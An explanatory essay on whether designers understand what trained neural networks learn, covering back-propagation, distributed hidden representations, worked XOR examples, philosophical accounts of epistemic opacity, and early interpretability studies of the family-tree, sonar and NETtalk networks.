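# Do designers understand what their neural networks have learned, and what do they answer for if they do not?

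## How a trained network stores what it has learned

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. It consists of many simple units with connections between them, and each connection has a number called a weight. Training adjusts the weights until the network's answers are right or nearly right. The weights then store what the network has learned.

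The people who build a network choose its layout and its training examples, and they can print every weight, but often they cannot say what the weights represent together. Around 2000, when networks were coming into use in medical, industrial and flight-control work, this raised two practical questions that remain today: in what sense designers understand what they have built, and whether an engineer can take responsibility for a system that nobody can explain. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of attempts to read the inner workings of current models, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

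### Units, weights and training

A unit takes the numbers arriving from other units, multiplies each by the weight on its connection and adds up the results. The simplest kind of unit outputs 1 (it "fires") if the sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Trainable networks mostly use a smooth version, an S-shaped curve climbing from 0 to 1, because training requires calculating how much a small change in the sum alters the output, and a sudden jump has no usable slope.

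A network's input units receive the data and its output units give the answer. One or more layers of hidden units may sit between them. The designer decides what the inputs and outputs mean, but nobody decides what the hidden units mean. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams wrote in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986) that the states of these units "are not specified by the task". Their paper set out back-propagation, the procedure used to train most later networks.

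Training starts from small random weights. For each example, the program computes the output layer by layer and compares it with the desired output. The total error, E = ½ Σ (y − d)², is half the sum of the squared differences between the actual outputs y and the desired outputs d, taken over all outputs and examples. The program then works backwards through the layers to find the gradient, which measures how much E would change if each weight changed slightly. It changes each weight by Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w, a small step in the direction that lowers the error, where ε is a small constant called the learning rate.

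Suppose an output unit gives 0.8 when the right answer is 0, and one of the units feeding it outputs 1. The slope of the S-curve where the output is 0.8 is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the gradient for that connection is 0.8 × 0.16 × 1 = 0.128. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weight falls by 0.064. A hidden unit has no right answer of its own, so the program works out its error from the errors of the units it feeds, multiplying each by the weight of the connection between them. The program then repeats the cycle. One of the networks in the 1986 paper needed 1,425 passes through its 64 examples.

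The designer writes the error measure and the update rule, but nothing in this training loop specifies what a hidden unit should stand for. The hidden units' roles develop through a long series of small corrections.

The aim of training is generalisation, meaning correct performance on inputs that the program did not use in training. Rumelhart and colleagues tested this with two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian. Each fact was a triple of a person, a relationship and a second person, and the network had to supply the third term from the first two. They trained it on 100 of the 104 triples, and it then answered the other four correctly. Four triples make a very small test, but the researchers could see why the network succeeded. People in matching positions in the two trees had ended up with similar hidden codes, so what the network learned about one family carried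 over to the other.

A learned representation is the pattern of hidden-unit activity by which a trained network encodes its input. It is usually distributed, meaning that each item is spread over many units and each unit takes part in representing many items. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985) gives a small example, in which a network had to pass eight input patterns through just three hidden units and reproduce them at the output. Three on-off units have exactly eight combinations, so one would expect a binary code, and training often produced one. In the printed example, however, four of the eight codes had a unit at 0.5, halfway between off and on. The first pattern became (0.5, 0, 0) and the last (0, 0, 0.5). This code works, though probably no engineer would have written it. No single hidden unit stands for any one pattern,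 and one has to read all three to tell which pattern came in.

This kind of sharing persists in current language models. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) reports that the same units help process both grammar and meaning, and that the two kinds of processing can be distinguished only by analyzing combinations of units.

### The contrast with expert systems

In the 1980s and 1990s, the obvious comparison for a neural network was the expert system, a program that draws conclusions from rules supplied by human specialists. One rule for diagnosing cars might be to suspect the battery if the engine does not turn over and the headlights are dim. If the program wrongly diagnoses a battery fault, an engineer can find the rule responsible and change it. Thousands of rules are hard to understand as a whole, but an engineer can still check each one.

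In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that an expert system stores its knowledge as explicit symbols, which people can inspect and correct at any time, whereas a network contains no "list" or "catalog" of what it has learned. A network also has no obvious place to make a repair. In the family-tree network, for example, changing one weight between two hidden layers can disturb the answers to many questions about many people.

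Baron (1994) points out in *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks* that building the rule base was the hardest part of building an expert system, because engineers struggled to get the knowledge out of human experts, for psychological as well as technical reasons. A network avoids that step and can learn distinctions for which its trainer could not write a procedure. This is a large part of its appeal, but it also means that nobody has a written version of the rules it learned. Baron counts the inability to explain decisions as a main drawback of networks in real applications, and by 1994 there was already enough work on extracting rules from trained networks to fill a survey.

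### Two networks with the same behaviour

Exclusive-or is the standard small example of a task that needs hidden units. The network receives two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 only when exactly one of them is 1.

A single threshold unit cannot compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The unit fires when w1·x1 + w2·x2 exceeds a threshold θ. It must stay silent when both inputs are 0, so θ cannot be negative. It must fire when either input alone is 1, so w1 and w2 must each exceed θ. Since θ is not negative, w1 + w2 also exceeds θ, and the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are 1.

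Two hidden units, h1 and h2, are enough to compute XOR, and they can do it in more than one way. In network A, h1 fires if x1 + x2 exceeds 0.5, h2 fires if x1 + x2 exceeds 1.5, and the output fires if h1 − h2 exceeds 0.5. In network B, h1 fires if x1 − x2 exceeds 0.5, h2 fires if x2 − x1 exceeds 0.5, and the output fires if h1 + h2 exceeds 0.5.

| x1, x2 | A: h1, h2 | A: output | B: h1, h2 | B: output |
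|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The two networks give the same output on every row but use different hidden codes. Network A in effect counts how many inputs are on. It gives (0, 1) and (1, 0) the same code, so its hidden units do not record which input was on. Network B's hidden units record which input is on when only one is, but they give "both off" and "both on" the same code. Someone who saw only the inputs and outputs could not tell which code a network was using, so behaviour alone does not show what a network represents.

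The difference can matter later. An engineer who wanted a second output to signal that both inputs are on could take it directly from h2 in network A, but could not get it from the hidden units of network B. The two networks can also give different outputs for inputs other than the four in the table. If a faulty sensor delivers 0.6 on both lines, network A outputs 1 because the sum is 1.2, while network B outputs 0 because the difference is 0.

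These two networks are hand-made, but training produces the same variety. In their 1985 report, Rumelhart and colleagues first drew a network with a single hidden unit, set by hand to fire when both inputs are on and then suppress the output. One that they trained came out as "a sort of mirror image", with a hidden unit that fires when neither input is on. Its output unit has a built-in push of +6.3, and each active input subtracts 4.2. One active input leaves 2.1, so the output comes on, while two leave −2.1, so it stays off. When no input is active, the hidden unit fires and its weight of −9.4 turns the output off. Rumelhart and colleagues taught networks this task hundreds of times, with only two failures, and wrote that they were "surprised by the kinds of representations our learning mechanism discovers".

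Part of the variety comes from the random starting weights. *Scenes from Exclusive-Or*, a study of back-propagation on simple functions, found that training was extremely sensitive to these weights, though a main measure was training time. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) provides more direct evidence by comparing two networks trained on the same task, learning the outline of an ellipse. Both reached an accuracy of about 0.99, but their hidden units were clearly different.

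*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) proves that, in one simple class of networks, the same outputs can come from different hidden codes. The units in these networks only add and multiply, so the output is W2·W1·x, where x is the input and W1 and W2 are the two tables of weights. If W1 is replaced by Q·W1 and W2 by W2·Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, the two changes cancel, and the output stays the same for every input while the hidden code changes. Braun, Grant and Saxe could even arrange the hidden codes of a set of items in the shape of an elephant without affecting the answers. Neither good generalisation nor robustness to noise in the inputs removes this freedom, but robustness to noise in the weights narrows it and pushes the network towards codes that reflect the structure of the task. Their simulations suggest the same for ordinary, nonlinear networks.

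It is less clear whether such differences harm large models. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two networks that output the same picture of a skull, one produced by an open-ended evolutionary search and the other by conventional training. The evolved network was far more orderly inside, whereas the trained one had split single concepts into disconnected, redundant pieces. The researchers suspect that this disorder makes large models somewhat worse at generalising, but a network that draws one picture is weak evidence for that.

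### Sealed boxes and opaque ones

Engineers commonly called neural networks black boxes, a phrase that conflated two situations. A box is sealed if people can observe only its inputs and outputs. It is opaque to a given person if that person cannot follow its inner workings even with full access to them.

The designers of a diagnostic network had its weights in a file. They could record the activity of any hidden unit on any input, change a weight and observe the effect, or run the same case a thousand times. A clinic that bought the network as a finished product may well have had no such access. Matthias calls networks black boxes by their very architecture, but for the designers this can be true only in the sense that the networks were hard to understand. Kurd and Kelly come closer to the difficulty in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, where they write that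 networks scatter their behaviour around the weights in "incomprehensible fashion".

Some trained networks could be understood completely. The 1986 paper prints and explains every weight of a network that detects whether a row of six on-off inputs is symmetrical about its middle. The network has two hidden units. In each, the weights on mirror-image positions are equal in size and opposite in sign, so the weighted inputs from a symmetrical row sum to zero. Both hidden units then stay off, and the output comes on by default. On either side of the middle, the sizes of the weights are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, so each of the eight possible half-rows has its own total, which only its mirror image can cancel. In an asymmetrical row the totals don't cancel, so one of the hidden units turns on and shuts off the output.

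That network has 17 adjustable numbers, and the family-tree network has 576 connection weights. Current language models have billions.

Even a small network that researchers can inspect completely can have more than one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each on exclusive-or, and then searched it exhaustively. They found 85 different sub-networks that each did the whole task perfectly alone, and each of these had on average 535.8 consistent interpretations as a circuit of logic gates.

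### Where networks were in use around 2000

By then networks were working outside the laboratory. *Industrial application of neural networks* (Lennox and colleagues, 2001) summarised a two-year investigation, with 24 international companies based in Britain, of their use in process monitoring and control. High-rise buildings had lifts that learned their users' traffic patterns. Matthias also describes a system that identified lung-cancer cells in microscope images, and NASA had projects on flight controllers that adapted during flight.

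The complaint about black boxes mattered for a different reason in each of these places. The cancer system was meant for areas with no experienced pathologist, so there might be nobody to question a wrong answer, and its output came with no reasons that a less experienced doctor might weigh. Its builders had tuned it to avoid missing cancers, which meant accepting more false alarms. The lifts raised a further difficulty because they kept learning while in service (online learning), so the weights in use a month later were not the ones the manufacturer had tested.

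In *Verification and validation of neural networks*, Taylor, Darrah and Moats (2003) thought it was enough for most uses to test a network on data similar to its training data, but for flight control and nuclear reactors they wanted checks as rigorous as those for ordinary software. An inspector can go through the written procedure of ordinary software line by line, but a network has only its weights. Kurd and Kelly describe the practical result in medicine, industrial control and defence, where safety-critical systems typically used networks only to give advice because nobody had produced a convincing argument that a network was safe.

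## What would count as understanding a learned representation

Joel Dudley helped build Deep Patient, a network that predicts illnesses from hospital records. He said of such networks that "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work" (quoted in Sullivan 2022, *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*). Both parts of this remark can be true, because there are several things a designer may know about a network: how it came about, what it does, what its hidden patterns stand for, and how those patterns lead to its answers. Knowing one of these doesn't guarantee knowing another.

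### Recipe, behaviour, content and mechanism

The recipe is everything that goes into making a network: the architecture (the layout of units and connections), the training data, the objective (the error measure that training reduces) and the learning rule. The behaviour is the output the network gives for each input. The content is what a hidden pattern stands for. The mechanism is how the patterns produce the output, described in steps a person can follow.

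| Kind of knowledge | Example, for a network that predicts illness | What it lets a person do |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe | The layout, the patient records, the error measure and the update rule | Rebuild the network or make a variant |
| Behaviour | Records of this sort usually get a high diabetes score | Forecast the answer to a similar case |
| Content | This hidden pattern stands for poor kidney function | Interpret what the network has registered about a patient |
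| Mechanism | The kidney pattern raises the diabetes score unless a second pattern cancels it | Find a faulty step and repair it |

In practice, people can have one of these kinds of understanding without the others. A hospital that buys the finished program may learn its behaviour well without seeing the training recipe. On the first day of training, the designer knows the recipe and little else. A researcher may establish that a pattern stands for poor kidney function without knowing how later layers use it.

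Someone who knows only the training recipe can try to fix a fault by adding examples and retraining. This often works, but it may change other answers too, and it doesn't show what caused the fault. A printout of every multiplication isn't enough to understand the mechanism either, because it doesn't show which steps mattered.

Whether a network counts as a black box therefore depends partly on what one wants to know about it. *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* attributes a similar view to Zednik (2021), who thinks it matters whether a person asks a where, how, what or why question.

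### Does the maker understand the product?

There is a simple argument that designers must understand their networks, since they made them:

1. The designer specifies the recipe.
2. The recipe and the random starting weights fix the trained network.
3. Whoever knows what fixes a thing understands it.

If all three premises are true, the designer understands the trained network.

The first premise is true only in a weak sense. Designers write the code line by line, but they mostly specify the data by referring to it. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observe in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that one could read out the contents of every training image to another person, who would still not grasp the whole. If the network keeps learning in use, its users supply some of the data, and the designers do not specify that part at all.

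The second premise holds if the recipe includes the hardware and the order of the examples. The hardware can make a difference. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, describes balloon-borne telescopes on which cosmic rays can corrupt stored data by flipping single bits. Reading the program would not reveal this fault.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise, and the example of a dog breeder casts doubt on it. The breeder chooses the parents, the feed and the training, which, together with chance, determine what the dog is like. The breeder can produce another like it and can predict its temperament fairly well. But when the dog goes lame, the breeder calls a vet to find out why, although the vet had no part in producing the dog.

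A defender of the argument could reply that the breeder knows the dog's parents but not which genes they passed on, and so doesn't know what determines the dog's traits. That seems fair, but a designer who knows the training data only as a folder of files is in a similar position. Creel gives a closer parallel, genetic programming, in which a computer breeds programs. It tries many candidates on a task, keeps the fittest, swaps parts between them and mutates them at random. The programmer wrote the breeding procedure and can say what class of algorithm the winning program uses, but may not know the algorithm itself.

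The defender's reply doesn't apply to a long computation, because a person can know its starting point completely. Consider a procedure that starts with a whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. This takes 10 steps from 26, 111 from 27 and 18 from 28. Someone who knows the rule and the number 27 knows everything that determines the result, but has to work through the steps, or find a shortcut, to learn that there are 111 of them. Even the full list of steps doesn't explain why 27 takes so much longer than its neighbours.

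*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) makes the same point about simulations, whose large-scale features often appear only when the program runs and require new terms to describe. Humphreys cites the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce "a mountain of computer tape" with nothing on it labelled temperature or turbulence.

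A researcher can know exactly how a network is trained and still not foresee the result. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts how a researcher discovered "grokking" after forgetting to stop a training run before a holiday. For a long time the network had seemed only to memorise its examples, and then it abruptly began to generalise.

The case of a lost source is different, and it supports the argument a little. Suppose a firm's payroll program survives only as machine code because somebody lost the source, the readable text its programmers wrote. The source determined the machine code, much as a recipe determines a trained network. Anyone who still had the source could find the line that computes overtime and see what it does. So in this case, knowing what determined the program does help someone understand it.

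The reason is that source code fixes a program by describing how the program will work. A training recipe fixes a network without doing so. It describes how to reduce an error, and the steps by which the finished network will reach its answers appear nowhere in it. A trained network is like machine code that never had a source. (People can sometimes work out what a routine does from machine code alone, so the lack of a source does not prove that there is nothing to find.)

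Premise 3 is plausible only in a narrower form, that someone understands a thing when they know what determines it and can see from this how it works. Under this narrower premise, knowing the recipe for a network is not enough to understand the trained network. Designers have a kind of maker's knowledge, but it is knowledge of how to make the network.

### What makes a visible process opaque

Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. These are roughly the steps that matter for knowing that the result is right. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. By this definition, most computer simulations are essentially opaque to humans, because they run through too many steps too fast.

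Humphreys considers this new and dates it to the 1940s, when machines first took over the work of getting from theory to result. In a March reply, Crooked Timber (2026) disputes the novelty. It argues that students of nature, minds and societies have long dealt with processes whose beginning and end they could observe but whose middle they could not, including many in their own brains. This is a fair correction to the history, but it does little for designers who claim to understand a network because they built it, since nobody makes that claim about their own brain.

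Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, points out a dilemma in the definition about which elements are relevant. If they are large stages of the computation, there are few enough that a scientist can know their results. If they are single additions, there are far too many to know, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

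This fits neural networks better, because any single multiplication in a network is easy to check, but people don't grasp why the multiplications together give "diabetes". It also makes opacity a matter of degree, so a very small network can be almost transparent while a large one is not. Most accounts attribute opacity to the observer's limited skill or to the limits of human nature, but Alvarado argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* (2021) that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from such limits.

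Creel also rejects the emphasis on speed. A computer does even a simple sum too fast to watch, but a person can check the log afterwards. The real obstacles are size and complexity, since checking a large program line by line could take longer than a human lifetime. A person who has traced one input to its output has understood only one path, which may be the easiest.

Creel divides transparency into three forms. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out. Run transparency is knowing what happened in a particular run, including the hardware and input data used. A person can have any of these without the others. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey, for example, knew what calculation they wanted, but only a comparison of two standard software packages revealed coding errors that the field had missed.

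In machine learning, functional transparency can refer to two algorithms, the one that does the learning and the one that results from it. Designers know the learning algorithm, which is part of the recipe. If the network is small enough, they can also trace every unit's response to a new image and so predict how the network will classify it. They still can't explain why the network succeeds or how much each unit contributes. In Creel's terms, they lack functional transparency for the learned algorithm, which is close to what the table above calls the mechanism.

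### Is there a shorter account to be found?

Lillicrap and Kording doubt that the algorithm a network learns can be compressed into a description that anyone could grasp. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for Go. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, are hard to compress below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and even the compressed versions are unreadable.

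They attribute this to the many facts about the world that no one could derive from a principle, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often carry them. A network that performs as well as people do must hold a great many such facts. The recipe, by contrast, fits into a few pages of code. It can be taught, and someone who knows it can build variants for new problems, whereas someone given only the finished weights can do little except repeat the original task. They therefore conclude that, for now, understanding lies in the recipe.

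Their argument shows that a complete account of a capable network will be long, but it gives weaker support for the claim that the account must be unreadable. A telephone directory doesn't compress well either, but anyone can use it because each entry stands on its own. A distributed representation has no separate entries, so an account of it would be hard to read because it is tangled as well as long.

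What a network learns can sometimes be compressed. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* reports that measures of a network's internal complexity typically fall when it groks, as though a compact procedure had replaced many memorised examples. In such cases there may be a short description of what the network has learned, at least for the part of the task that follows a rule.

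Lillicrap and Kording allow that researchers may one day find an "intermediate language" for describing trained networks, but they set a severe test for it. Engineers would have to be able to use it to write a strong image classifier or Go player directly, with no training. By that standard, a cardiologist does not understand the heart, because she cannot build one. A more reasonable test might be repair, in which someone predicts what a particular change inside the network will do, makes the change, and turns out to be right.

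Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, had already considered what such a language could be like. ("Connectionism" was the usual name for using neural networks to model the mind.) He distinguishes two levels of description. The conceptual level uses the words people use to think about a task, such as "go" and "went" for a network that learns English past tenses. The subconceptual level describes the activity of single units. In the past-tense network, "go" is a large pattern over very fine features, such as a rounded sound between a front sound and a back one.

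Smolensky's central hypothesis is that intuitive processing can generally be described completely, formally and precisely only at the subconceptual level. Descriptions in everyday concepts will be incomplete, informal or approximate. They can still be very useful, since they relate to the exact account roughly as classical mechanics relates to quantum mechanics.

If this is right, the designer of a medical network can describe it only approximately in terms that a doctor recognises, such as kidneys and blood pressure, and an exact description would contain no such terms. Smolensky offered the idea as a hypothesis about human intuition and did not try to prove it. The symmetry detector from 1986 can be described exactly in familiar terms, but its task has a simple rule, and designers use networks mainly for tasks where they know of no such rule.

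McCloskey (1991) drew a related lesson for psychology in *Networks and Theories*, arguing that a connectionist network is neither a theory of human cognition nor a simulation of one, though it may help people develop theories. Suppose a network learns to read words aloud and makes the same mistakes as children. Its builders may still be unable to explain how either the network or the children read. The network's success might come from the principle they had in mind, or from something incidental such as the number of hidden units. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) similarly complained in *Connectionism and cognitive architecture* that researchers explored networks by running them to see what they would do, and so had little idea what the networks were good for in general.

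Goldsmith (1998), answering a later critic, questioned whether networks with distributed representations lacked theory, and whether psychologists should give them up for more transparent ones. A defender of these networks can say that the theory consists of general principles, for instance that similar inputs get similar codes, and that the network only shows what follows from them. This is reasonable, but an engineer who has to explain one wrong diagnosis needs to understand the particular network as well as the principles.

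Complete information about an artificial network does not settle what it would mean to understand how it computes. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) treats this as a question for research even when the network's connections, dynamics, learning rule and entire training history are all known.

### Understanding the network and understanding the world

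Designers may need less of this knowledge than it seems. Sullivan argues that people can learn about the world from a model without understanding its inner detail, and that the usual obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is about.

Sullivan's leading example is a simple model of segregation that Thomas Schelling described in 1971. He placed two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin when fewer than 30 per cent of its neighbours were of its own kind. The coins ended up segregated. Everyone could follow the rule, yet the model showed only how segregation could arise. It could not explain segregation in any actual city until researchers had evidence that people's preferences about their neighbours influence where they move, which began to arrive in the 1990s. Knowing the simulation's programming language or the order in which the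 coins moved would not have helped.

Sullivan applies the same reasoning to Deep Patient. Its builders trained it on the records of more than 700,000 patients and tested how well it predicted 78 medical problems in 76,214 of them. It was more accurate than earlier methods, so it shows that past records can predict a range of diseases, but it doesn't explain why a certain marker is associated with schizophrenia. In Sullivan's view, that explanation would come from medical evidence about the marker, not from a closer look at the model's weights.

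The distinction is useful, but the two kinds of ignorance are harder to separate in a neural network than in Schelling's checkerboard model. Schelling chose the rule, so everyone knew which claim about the world needed testing. With a trained network, somebody first has to find out what it relies on. Sullivan mentions a classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, which collecting evidence about wolves would not have exposed.

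In a later paper, Sullivan writes that what matters is the "higher-level abstract features" a model relies on, and how well outside evidence supports them. This standard requires knowing what those features are, but not the full details of the mechanism. It applies to scientists who want to learn about disease or wolves. An engineer who has to correct the network also needs to know where to intervene.

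### Does a hidden pattern represent anything?

To say that a hidden pattern has content is to assume that it stands for something. A sceptic can deny this on the grounds that the pattern is a row of numbers, the designer gave it no meaning, and the label "snow" is the observer's. On this view, saying that the network represents snow is a figure of speech, like saying that a river "wants" to reach the sea.

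Both sides of the 1980s debate rejected such thorough scepticism. Fodor and Pylyshyn, among the harshest critics of connectionism, agreed that networks have representational states but objected that these states lack the structure of a language, in which the same parts combine into new wholes. This agreement left open which pattern represents what, and Smolensky conceded that there was no systematic or general answer to that question.

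Suppose a hidden pattern appears in the wolf classifier whenever a photograph shows a wolf. If all the wolves are standing on snow, the pattern could represent either wolves or snow. To tell which it represents, the analyst needs photographs that show one without the other, such as a wolf on grass and a husky on snow. If the pattern appears for the husky but not for the wolf, "snow" is the better label.

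Even a perfect match of this kind shows only that an observer can detect snow from the pattern. The network may not use that information. For example, two hidden units, h1 and h2, might feed the output with equal weights, so that the answer depends only on h1 + h2. If h1 is larger for every outdoor photograph and h2 is larger for every indoor one, an analyst could tell indoors from outdoors without a single mistake. But changing the activity from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.3, 0.7) would reverse the analyst's reading without changing the network's answer, because the sum is still 1.

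An analyst can test directly whether a network uses a pattern in its hidden units by changing that pattern. Suppose the network correctly calls a husky on grass a dog. The analyst sets the hidden units to the pattern that snow normally produces and leaves everything else alone. If the pattern stands for snow and the network uses snow to recognise wolves, the answer should change to "wolf". Removing the pattern when the network is shown a husky on snow should change "wolf" back to "dog". The analyst should also try random changes of the same size, because enough damage of any kind can alter an answer.

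A representation should also be able to be wrong. If white sand sets off the pattern labelled "snow" and the network calls a dog on a beach a wolf, it makes sense to say that the network misrepresented sand as snow. The label then explains an error that the analyst did not use to choose it. If the analyst instead widens the label after every surprise, to "snow or sand" and then to "snow, sand or bedsheets", it becomes a list of whatever sets off the pattern.

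A sceptic could still object that the beach photograph fits "snow, sometimes mistaken" but fits "large pale area" just as well, and that under the second label the network made no mistake. Further photographs would rule out some labels and suggest others. Méloux and colleagues met the same problem even in their tiny exclusive-or network. Knowing the recipe can help, because the training photographs show what the pattern was useful for, but if every pale area in them was snow, they fit both labels equally well.

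This is a good reason not to expect a single correct label, but some labels are still better than others. In the two-unit example, "indoors" fails the intervention test, while "snow" and "pale area" both pass. An engineer can often work with either of those, since either is enough to anticipate that the network may make mistakes on beach scenes.

Researchers can now apply such tests far more thoroughly to language models than to brains, because they can measure, replicate and manipulate everything that happens inside a model. But *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* calls the field "pre-paradigmatic", with many intriguing results and little consensus on an overall framework. Two researchers may therefore agree on every measurement of a hidden pattern and disagree about whether it represents anything.

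## Looking directly at hidden units

Researchers started looking inside trained networks almost as soon as they could train them by back-propagation. Between 1986 and 1990 they examined networks that completed family trees, distinguished mines from rocks by sonar, read English aloud and predicted the next word of a sentence. In each, they found patterns in the hidden units that a person could name. Most of this was knowledge of content, in the sense used in the previous section. Testing whether a network used the information its patterns seemed to represent required a different kind of experiment.

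### Drawing the weights

For a small network, a weight diagram may be enough. It has a panel for each hidden unit, and each panel contains a rectangle for each incoming connection. The rectangle is white if the weight is positive and black if it is negative, and its size shows the weight's magnitude. The analyst looks for something that the inputs with white rectangles have in common and the others lack.

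In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) drew such diagrams for the family-tree network. The network had one input unit for each of 24 people and 12 input units for relationships, so nothing in the input made any two people look alike. The people units fed six hidden units, and the relationship units fed another six. Two more hidden layers, of 12 and 6 units, led to the 24 outputs. In each panel, Hinton put the weights for the English people in one row and those for their Italian counterparts directly below.

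One unit mainly separated the English from the Italians, and most of the others ignored nationality. Another encoded a person's generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The training examples never mentioned generation or branch. None of these units encoded a person's sex, which was surprising at first. According to Hinton, each relationship word already fixes the sex of the answer (an aunt is a woman), so the sex of the first person adds nothing. One of the six relationship units did predict the sex of the answer.

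The network's behaviour fits this reading. When Hinton tested it on facts left out of training, it had a slight tendency to activate the right person's counterpart in the other family, as one would expect if the two families shared most of their code. A second run, from different starting weights, got one of the four test facts wrong.

Hinton had also made the diagrams easier to read. After every update the program shrank each weight by 0.2 per cent, so weights that did little to reduce the error shrank towards zero. The published diagrams show the network after 1,500 passes through the examples with this shrinking. Without it, 573 passes were enough to make the error negligible. An engineer who trained only for correct answers would have stopped earlier, with a network that was harder to read.

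Gorman and Sejnowski (1988) examined the weights together with the signal. Their network had to tell whether a sonar echo came from a metal cylinder, standing in for a mine, or from a roughly cylindrical rock. It received each echo as 60 numbers, each giving the energy in one frequency band. *Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks*, a description of the data set maintained by Scott Fahlman, reports results for networks of several sizes. Each network was trained on half of the 208 echoes and tested on the other half. A network with no hidden units got 73.1 per cent right, one with three got 87.6 and one with twelve got 90.4. Three trained human listeners scored between 88 and 97 per cent, though they may have heard details that the 60 numbers left out.

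Baron recounts how Gorman and Sejnowski interpreted the version with three hidden units. They multiplied each input by its weight to see what each frequency band contributed to a hidden unit. The weights for the highest and lowest frequencies were negative, so a signal spread over a wide band turned the unit off. Between these extremes, positive and negative weights alternated. Suppose two neighbouring bands have weights of −1 and +1. If the energy rises gently from 0.4 to 0.5, they contribute only 0.1 together, but if it jumps from 0 to 1, they contribute 1. Narrow, abrupt signals, which were typical of rocks, therefore turned a hidden unit on, and a weak response from any one of the three units was enough for the network to answer "rock". If all three stayed off, it answered "cylinder".

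This short explanation suggests that the network should mistake a rock with a wide-band echo for a cylinder. But the network classified some of these rocks correctly, because its weights matched the exact positions of peaks and dips in their echoes. Even with three hidden units, the explanation left out part of what the network had learned.

### Comparing whole patterns

Larger networks need another method. *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) describes NETtalk, a network trained to turn spelling into speech sounds. It had 80 hidden units and 18,629 adjustable numbers. Its 203 input units represented a window of seven letters, and its 26 output units represented the sound of the middle one. After training on the 1,000 most common English words, the version Sejnowski and Rosenberg analysed got 95 per cent of the sounds right.

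It could hardly have done this for English in general by memorising words. Sejnowski and Rosenberg estimated that the weights held about 80,000 bits of information, while their 20,012-word dictionary held nearly 2,000,000. A version with 120 hidden units, trained on the same 1,000 words, got 77 per cent of the sounds in the full dictionary right, so it must have learned regularities, but this score doesn't show which ones.

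About a fifth of the hidden units were strongly active for any given letter. A few had an obvious role, such as one that responded only to vowels, but most took part in several regularities. Sejnowski and Rosenberg therefore compared whole patterns of activity, using cluster analysis:

1. They recorded the activity of all 80 hidden units for each letter of each word.
2. They sorted these records by letter-to-sound correspondence, such as "c" pronounced as "k", and averaged each group. This gave 79 averages of 80 numbers each.
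3. They calculated the distance between every two averages and joined the closest pair.
4. They repeated the last step, treating each joined group as a single item, until everything belonged to one tree.

A made-up example with two hidden units shows how the tree forms. Let the average patterns be (0.9, 0.1) for "a", (0.8, 0.2) for "e", (0.1, 0.7) for "t" and (0.3, 0.9) for "d". The two vowels are 0.14 apart and join first. The two consonants, 0.28 apart, join next. The distance between the two groups, measured between their most distant members, is 1.0, so they join much higher up the tree. The analyst concludes that the main division is between vowels and consonants.

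NETtalk showed the same main division, and the separation was complete. Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks trained from different random weights. The final weights were completely different, and no unit in one network had an identifiable counterpart in another, but the three trees had the same hierarchy apart from some details. Very different hidden codes can produce the same outputs, so the similarity of the three networks' arrangements is a reason to look for content in patterns across many units.

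But the vowel division may partly reflect the designers' choices. NETtalk's output units stood for features of pronunciation, such as tongue height in vowels, so the correct outputs for vowels and consonants already differed. In *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, Rosenberg (1987) replaced these features with a separate output unit for each speech sound. Vowels and consonants still separated, with two exceptions, and the vowels were arranged by tongue height and by where in the mouth a speaker forms them. The network's errors followed the same pattern.

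Rosenberg then discovered that much of this arrangement was already present in the spellings. In a table of which letters stand for which vowel sounds, sounds made in similar ways tend to have similar spellings. The network had picked up a real regularity of English, but finding it in the hidden units doesn't show that they did anything elaborate to get it, because similar inputs tend to produce similar hidden patterns even in an untrained network.

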